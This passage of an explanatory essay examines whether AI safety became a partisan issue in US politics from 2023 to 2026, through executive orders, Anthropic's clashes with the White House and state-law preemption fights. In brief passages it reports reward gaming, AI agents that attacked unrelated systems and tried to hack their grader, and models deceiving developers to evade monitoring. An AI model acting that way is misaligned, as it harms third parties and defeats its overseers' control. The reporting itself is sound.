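# Is AI safety becoming a partisan left-wing issue in US politics?

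## How AI safety acquired party associations, 2023 to 2025

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, chiefly the loss of human control over advanced systems, their misuse to kill large numbers of people, and other catastrophes. Most of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023, American politicians of both parties said they were worried about these models. By late 2026, President Donald Trump was dismissing calls for a slowdown, Democrats had won Congress, and candidates had campaigned on AI rules. Has AI safety become a partisan issue, meaning one on which the parties' leaders, lawmakers or voters take clearly opposed sides, and is it now a left-wing issue?

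AI safety is becoming a partisan issue partly, and mostly among political leaders. Trump and several of his allies treat "AI safety" as a left-wing phrase, and his administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body. Elected Republicans as a whole are less united, and Republican voters have told pollsters that they too want AI developed carefully.

People who call AI safety "partisan" may mean that the parties disagree, that voters are polarised, or that the cause itself is left-wing. Any of these can be true without the others. A president can oppose a policy that his own voters like. Voters may later divide by following elite cues, which are signals from a party leader or trusted media figure about which side supporters should take. A proposal can have mostly Democratic sponsors because Democrats held office when it came up, without depending on any left-wing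 premise. To show that the cause is left-wing, a critic would have to show that wanting to prevent, for example, an engineered pandemic depends on progressive beliefs.

The evidence on these claims comes from the labels that leaders attach to AI safety, officials' positions and votes, voters' opinions, and campaign money. Most of the labels date from 2023 to 2025.

### What people mean by "AI safety"

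In June 2024 the news site Axios, in *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, compared "AI safety" to "election integrity" because everyone claims to support it, but its meaning depends on the speaker. Researchers had adopted the term about a decade earlier to refer to the fear that an advanced AI might develop aims hostile to humanity. Other specialists then warned about biased software in policing, lending and hiring. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added "guardrails" to stop chatbots from repeating falsehoods and hate speech, and these were also called safety measures. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, led an effort to redefine "safe" AI as AI without such guardrails. The article describes an ideological dispute within the technology industry, among people like Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Yann LeCun, and mentions no lawmakers.

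The term "AI safety" still covers a wide range of issues. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, an overview of policy up to the end of 2025, defines the term to include both hiring software that marks down résumés containing the word "women" and pathogens engineered with AI. It finds that the topics tied to race and gender have become contentious, while bans on fake intimate images and openness about AI incidents still have broad support in both parties.

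Whether AI safety is partisan depends on what the term means. The parties divide along familiar lines on bias but often agree on child protection, where some of the keenest supporters of regulation are Republicans. Fights over new data centres are usually about electricity bills, land and water, and a person can oppose a data centre without any view on whether AI might escape human control. Catastrophic risk is harder to classify because it had no obvious link to either party at first and then acquired partisan associations from these other issues.

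### The bipartisan start

In May 2023 Altman urged a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to create a licensing agency for the most capable models. Its chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, took up the idea and announced a joint framework that September. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, the law blog Inside Privacy reported.

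The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as recorded in AGORA, would have required companies developing models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, companies would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents, and the body could have audited applicants. The senators also wanted export controls against China and Russia, strict limits on generative AI for children, and a right to sue companies whose systems violate civil rights. A conservative Republican had therefore endorsed a document that combined frontier-model testing with civil rights seven weeks before President Joe Biden signed one that did the same.

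Five days after the announcement, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, gathered almost two dozen executives, civil rights advocates and union leaders behind closed doors. He hosted the forum with one other Democrat and two Republicans, and more than 60 senators attended. According to the Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, and every participant raised a hand. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt spoke about existential risk, and that independent assessment of AI systems seemed to have wide support in the room.

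The show of hands reflected agreement that government should act, but hardly any on how much. Some members of Congress worried more about overregulation and others more about the risks, and Jalonick and O'Brien noted that these differences often fell along party lines. Todd Young of Indiana, one of the Republican hosts, said he had joined partly to make sure that "we don't act more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Even in this friendliest of years, Republican doubts included both distrust of government and distrust of the companies, and only distrust of government was an argument for fewer rules.

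### Biden's order and its repeal

With no new law from Congress, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Until federal testing guidance existed, companies had to disclose what their own tests had found about biological weapons, the exploitation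 of software flaws, self-replication, and the use of software "to influence real or virtual events".

All this is AI safety in the narrow sense, although a critic worried about speech could read political persuasion into the last item. But the order was 36 pages long, and section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", gave agencies instructions on AI in sentencing, policing, welfare benefits, hiring and housing. The safety and civil rights provisions were mostly separable, and a later president could have removed section 7 and kept the reporting rules in section 4. But they overlapped in a few places. The order's definition of red-teaming gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as its first example of a flaw, and a planned "AI safety program" for health care was to include bias and discrimination among the harms it tracked.

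At an Iowa rally that December, Trump promised to cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) promised the repeal in its platform of 8 July 2024, saying the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The two-sentence plank does not mention weapons tests or loss of control.

Other critics objected to Biden's executive order for reasons unrelated to the culture war. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order burdened small businesses and could cost America its lead over China. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, faulted Biden for trying "to make AI laws by executive decree". Because an executive order needs no votes from the other party, no Republican had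 a stake in defending this one, and its testing rules became associated with Biden along with everything else in it.

Defenders of the order replied that its security provisions had never been left-wing. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on it in the White House, told TIME that a campaign that considered those safeguards "radical liberal ideas" should concern every American. TIME also published a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger AI rules. In the poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" over racing to develop extremely powerful AI. The question's wording encouraged a cautious answer, but it did so equally for both parties, and the lack of any gap between them suggests that the public was not polarised on the issue when the platform appeared.

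Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was paragraph (ggg) of an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's actions together, according to CounselStack's copy of the US Code. That looks more like a general reversal of Biden's actions than a judgement on model testing. Three days later Trump signed another order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", though Fortune (2025) pointed out that it didn't name the policies that stood in the way. The new order required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, including the testing work (Federal Register, 2025).

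The Trump administration then moved away from the term "AI safety" in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In March, according to the German Marshall Fund, the federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the testing body inside NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

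Yet the same statement assigns CAISI to test commercial models, under voluntary agreements, for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which Chris MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, treats the survival of the institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support. That reading is optimistic, because the compulsory reporting was gone and the list of risks leaves out loss of control. Still, the administration would have closed the office if it had thought that testing models for bioweapons knowledge was a left-wing project.

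### The "woke AI" argument

"Woke AI" is a conservative label for AI systems or AI rules said to impose progressive views or censorship. The argument behind it starts from the premise that if most people come to get their history, news and advice from a handful of models, whoever decides what those models may say will hold a power that no editor ever had. In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world" and that a small group of "partisan social engineers" wanted to set its values (Fortune, 2023). He later told The Free Press that AI censorship was "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship (*Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*).

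In February 2024 Google gave critics an example of a company adjusting its product towards a social goal and misrepresenting history as a result. Its Gemini chatbot's new tool for making pictures of people showed historical figures as the wrong race. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Google paused the tool after Musk and others called the company "woke". Google's Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, admitted that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes, which Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* summarised: Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range makes no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

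Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, extends the argument from companies to government, using the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as his example. Both chambers of Congress voted unanimously in 2018 to create CISA to guard networks and power grids. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a 2025 report by the committee's majority, concludes that CISA went on to press social media companies to act against lawful speech. Cruz's reasoning is that if a security agency with unanimous support could drift into policing opinion, an AI safety agency could too, and less visibly, because it would shape answers before anyone read them. The committee therefore wants limits on CAISI, so that it cannot curtail speech "in the name of addressing so-called harms".

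Trump acted on the argument on 23 July 2025, when he announced that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Michigan Public, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025) and signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its terms are milder than its title suggests. Vendors can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind a model's judgments, national security systems can have exceptions, and Trump accepts in the text that government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The order's version of neutrality is itself slanted, though, because diversity, equity and inclusion is the only "dogma" it names.

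At its best, the complaint about "woke" guardrails is a serious argument about unaccountable power. AI safety advocates make a similar argument when they object to a few companies steering systems that nobody else can inspect. Musk has raised both concerns, warning senators about existential risk in 2023 and campaigning against "woke" guardrails in 2024.

Content moderation and catastrophic-risk work are separate activities, and the argument wrongly treats them as one. Content moderation covers what a chatbot may say about race, vaccines or elections. Catastrophic-risk researchers test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and whether it can evade its operators. The Gemini failure came from the tuning of an image product, and it has no bearing on whether a bioweapons test is sound. Andreessen had grouped the two activities together before Gemini existed.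 Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) recounts that in October 2023 he published a list of "bad ideas" that put "existential risk" alongside "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "ESG" (investing by environmental and social criteria).

He had some real overlap to point to. In law, Biden's order tied discriminatory outputs to red-teaming. In public institutions and their funding, NIST's scientific partnership covered both "AI fairness" and "AI safety", so one instruction could remove both. Companies use the same training methods to teach a model to refuse a slur and to refuse a nerve-agent recipe. The evidence of overlap in staff is weaker. Andreessen said that many social media "censors" had moved into AI work, and MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative advocacy site, repeated the claim approvingly. It may well be true of trust-and-safety departments,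 but it does not apply to the researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities. Cruz's case has a similar gap, because his committee's findings are about CISA and its parent department, Homeland Security, while the AI Safety Institute belonged to Commerce.

### Effective altruism and the Democrats

Researchers on catastrophic risk were linked to Democrats in a different way, through their funders. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, funds much of the AI safety field. Its best-known donors have mostly given to Democrats. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose Open Philanthropy was for years the field's largest funder, pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder whom a jury later convicted of fraud, was among the biggest Democratic donors of the 2022 midterms.

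People with ties to the movement or its funders also took government jobs. Jason Matheny, who had founded a Georgetown University research centre with a large Open Philanthropy grant, joined the Biden White House in 2021. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with long-standing ties to the movement, became head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute in 2024. Republicans who looked at who was funding AI safety and who was writing the government's tests had reasonable grounds to suspect that their political opponents were running it.

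It is doubtful that these ties make the movement a party project. A donor can back Democrats out of dislike for Trump and fund AI research out of fear of AI, so the first gift reveals little about the second. Much of the movement's money goes to malaria nets and farm animal welfare, which are not part of the Democratic platform. Bankman-Fried's company also hedged between the parties, with his fellow executive Ryan Salame giving more than $20 million to Republicans in the same election cycle. Matheny had earlier run the intelligence community's research agency under Barack Obama and then under Trump. Experts also tend to join whichever administration is hiring, which was Biden's from 2021 to January 2025. Still, the ties were real enough for David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to use them in accusations against the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

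## The White House case against AI safety advocates, and the replies

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has presented itself since its founding as the safety-minded AI company. That made it the natural target for officials who distrusted talk of AI safety. Its quarrel with the Trump administration escalated over an essay in October 2025, and by September 2026 it had drawn in the president and the heads of rival companies.

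### The October 2025 exchange

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at modern AI, he wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature". Anthropic's latest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark also recalled a program that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, trained in 2016 to race a boat in a video game. The boat drove in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, since developers can reward only something close to what they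 want.

His policy advice was mild. He wanted companies to publish more about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, and he wanted AI specialists to listen to people more and press their theories on them less. But he also wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and anyone who already suspected Anthropic of exploiting fear could read that as a plan to do so.

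The next day David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", responded to Clark on X. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules to serve its own interest, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. White House frustration with Anthropic had been building for months, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

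Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* also reports his argument that AI products should carry the equivalent of food and medicine labels. He thought modest rules now would help avoid the kind of restrictive reaction that held back nuclear power.

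Sacks denied that he was singling Anthropic out. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had portrayed itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". He had some grounds for saying so. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and a month before the row, Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, had described the company's distance from the administration as something that set it apart from its competitors.

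Other people then turned a dispute about one company into one between political camps. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the effective altruism and AI safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left that was angry at losing influence. Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks answered that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Hoffman's defence probably confirmed what Sacks's followers already believed about Anthropic.

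Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which listed a $200 million agreement with the Department of War (the Pentagon), the use of Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic's public praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He also denied that Claude had an unusual political slant, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that had found Claude less biased than most rivals. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described this last point as a response to Sacks's accusation that the company was producing "woke AI". The statement reads as though Anthropic had a lot to lose, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) identified the stakes as government contracts and influence over policy.

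### Testing the regulatory-capture argument

Sacks's charge depends on several claims about Anthropic, and some hold up much better than others.

Anthropic helped to bring about state regulation, but supporting one California law does not make it "principally responsible" for what legislators did across the country. It was the only major AI company to publicly support that law, SB 53, a 2025 measure on safety disclosure by frontier developers. It had also opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but so did the Senate, which rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Clark said that the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress, and Amodei still preferred a single federal standard.

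The claim about startups looks weaker. SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This answers only part of the complaint, because startups that train their own models are potential competitors, and regulatory capture works by hurting competitors. A rival that grew past the threshold would feel the cost of compliance more than Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year.

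Sacks also worried that a young company could cope with one state's rules but not with a "patchwork" of fifty different sets. This concern supports having one federal law, which Anthropic says it wants too. Sacks and Anthropic disagree about whether states should wait until Congress passes one.

The suspicion that fear serves Anthropic's business became more plausible as the company prospered. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had posted two consecutive profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants more regulation, but he objects to letting the industry write it. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Trent (2026) called existential risk the company's marketing department.

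But Anthropic's positions have also cost it money. It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and later lost its federal contracts because it wouldn't drop its limits on military use. Trump's argument also undercuts Sacks's. In September 2026 he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin these companies, they cannot also be a scheme to enrich them. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

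The evidence on personnel supports Sacks. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers, which annoyed Trump's AI officials, and then called off hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that Biden's officials planned to confine AI to a handful of large companies, and Sacks argued that the officials behind this agenda now worked for Anthropic (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had hired from both parties and that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials. The Democratic donors Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried were early investors in Anthropic, though neither ran it.

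These connections explain the administration's distrust, but they do not make Anthropic's policies left-wing. On China, the company is more hawkish than the White House. Sacks argues that China is the only country that can beat America in AI and that regulation would help it do so. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up the race. Amodei accepts that America must stay ahead, but thinks selling advanced chips to China endangers America's lead far more than a state disclosure law does. He cited two conservative Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, in support.

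### Vance and OpenAI between the camps

Vice President JD Vance made a version of the capture argument before Sacks did. In his February 2025 Paris speech, he dismissed hand-wringing about safety and told governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety rules. By May he sounded less certain. He told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the result. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause in such a scenario, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

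That October, Vance said that AI would probably both help and hurt, and that the country should aim to "maximize as much of the good and minimize as much of the bad". Amodei quoted these words in his statement and wrote that they captured Anthropic's view perfectly. This let him claim the vice president's support against the president's adviser, but Vance had not endorsed any particular rule, and almost anyone could agree with what he said. When Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September 2026, Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats urged Congress to act (Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

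OpenAI tried for longer to stay on good terms with both sides. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators in 2023 for a licensing agency. In January 2025 he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre venture. OpenAI did not campaign for SB 53, and said after it passed that it could "live with it". This let the company keep talking about the dangers of AI while Anthropic took most of the criticism for wanting rules.

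### The Pentagon, Mythos and Fable

Amodei spent part of December 2025 in Washington trying to repair relations, meeting Trump officials and senators of both parties (Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Relations soured again when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 Trump accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon and ordered agencies to "immediately cease" using its technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the decision as hardening political and cultural battle lines across Silicon Valley.

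The government had a reasonable argument that voters elect a president, not a software supplier, to command the armed forces. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Altman said it preserved similar limits. If he was right, the limits alone do not explain why Trump cut Anthropic off from the whole government.

Soon afterwards an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, alarmed the administration itself. It was so good at finding software flaws that in April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, PBS News reported. By May the White House was considering an executive order on AI safety and security. Shivaram (2026) reported that some officials still opposed regulation because they feared it would slow innovation and alienate technology leaders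 close to Trump. O'Brien's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* observed that government screening of commercial models would have looked like a return to the Biden rules that Trump had promised to undo. Trump called off the order (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026).

In June the two sides quarrelled again, over export controls and another powerful Anthropic model, Fable. This time the administration treated the model as dangerous. In July Trump told CNBC that "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible" (Subramanian, in *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but 'as little as possible'*). By then a Republican administration was acting on one of the risks that safety researchers study, the use of AI in cyberattacks, while resisting general rules about it.

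### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people developing AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Four days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

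Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared this process would outpace people's ability to control it. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

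Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with governments' help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers could learn a great deal from present models.

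Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI too. Musk, who had sided with Sacks eleven months earlier, wrote "Dario is right" (Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Their support made it harder to describe the slowdown as the project of one company with Democratic allies.

Trump rejected it anyway. On 13 September, in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (AFP's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026)). He still accepted that AI needed some regulation, but PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) noted that he gave no specifics. By the next day he had gone further. In a series of posts, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG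 AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. This gave Republican voters with no settled view of AI a very clear cue from their president.

Sacks, who had left his job as AI czar in March but still co-chaired the president's technology council, made a more careful case. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He had no objection to Anthropic and OpenAI choosing to slow down, but he objected to what they wanted in return, which was relief from antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would displace product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This is the strongest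 form of the capture argument, because if the leading companies agree to limit their pace of development, they may also protect their lead. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Sacks would instead make companies pay for the harm their products cause. He said he agreed on this with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, so the position is not confined to the right. Its weakness is that liability applies after the harm is done. A carmaker can compensate the victims of bad brakes, but no AI company could afford to compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it as careful as the danger warrants.

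In the same round of interviews, Sacks told Bloomberg that the US should have some standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent of AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). That is close to Amodei's first step, although Sacks questioned whether METR, an evaluator Amodei had named, was independent enough. Two days later, at a Politico event, Sacks said that no new regulation was needed (Rozen, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant voluntary standards in the first.

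The attacks online were cruder. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". Some posters described the warnings as a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist ends. Each line of attack became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups with industry backing. The White House also shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

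Johnston found that people with a stake in light regulation heavily promoted the left-wing label. He did not show that anyone coordinated the posts, since a resignation thread with 173 million views would have prompted many critics to post independently. He chose accounts because they were spreading the message, so his counts don't measure how many people believed it. He also found critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss AI risk as industry hype. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the safety warnings were a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election, but they had no better proof of coordination.

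### Safety, regulation or particular companies?

Hostility to Anthropic explains some of the administration's conduct, especially the severity of the Pentagon's break with the company. It does not explain why, in September 2026, Sacks also criticised OpenAI and Trump dismissed an idea that Musk supported. The administration did not oppose all safety work. It kept a federal office to test models for cyber and biological risks, and its Treasury secretary warned banks about Mythos.

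Opposition to binding rules fits the record better. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, his administration tried to block state laws, and he dropped his own order when it began to resemble government screening. He created a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, but investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week were still celebrating the administration's hands-off approach to regulation (KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*).

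Trump's rhetoric goes further than this policy requires. A government can believe that AI might escape human control and still prefer lawsuits to licences, which is roughly what Sacks's argument implies. But Trump told his supporters that the danger was a hoax and that Democrats were behind it. Republicans who believe him have no reason to vote for independent audits of frontier models, which they could still support if they accepted Sacks's view.

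## Where Republican and Democratic politicians stand

Republicans in Congress defied the White House over AI a year before Trump called the danger a hoax. In 2025 the administration and much of the technology industry wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a temporary form of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws. The proposal divided Republicans from one another more than it divided them from Democrats.

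### The moratorium fight

House Republicans put the moratorium into Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which the House passed by one vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would have voted no if she had known the moratorium was in the bill, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill as long as its provisions affect the budget. A moratorium on state AI laws might not have qualified, so the Senate Commerce Committee made compliance with it a condition of federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

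By then, many Republicans in the states opposed the moratorium. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo child-protection measures her legislature had just passed, and that the legislature could not act again for two years. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson broke with their party, which held only 53 seats.

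Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, then offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of law. Blackburn had a particular reason to bargain because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She abandoned the deal after Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and others protested angrily to her office. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed removing the moratorium, and early on 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

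That margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". The governors who signed the letter and the three rebel senators are better evidence of Republican opinion, because they took their positions while the result was still open. But even they were mostly defending states' right to legislate, and many of the laws at stake concerned children, fake images or consumer protection.

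### Preemption after the vote

Late in 2025 Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but could not get agreement. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, Trump also asked for draft legislation that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. That exception suited the conservatives who had helped to defeat the moratorium.

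In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three existing state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it worse than nothing as written.

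The state laws required developers to report certain cases in which a model deceived them to evade their controls or monitoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the federal draft left these cases out of its definition of a critical safety incident, although the definition was broader in not requiring actual harm. For people worried about loss of control, the trade would have meant giving up a rule written for that danger.

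Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would still have blocked some state rules for three years. By December Trahan had revised it to let stronger state laws stand, and two rival bills also let them stand. Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws, and the main published bills on frontier AI no longer propose to override stronger ones.

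### Why populist conservatives want rules

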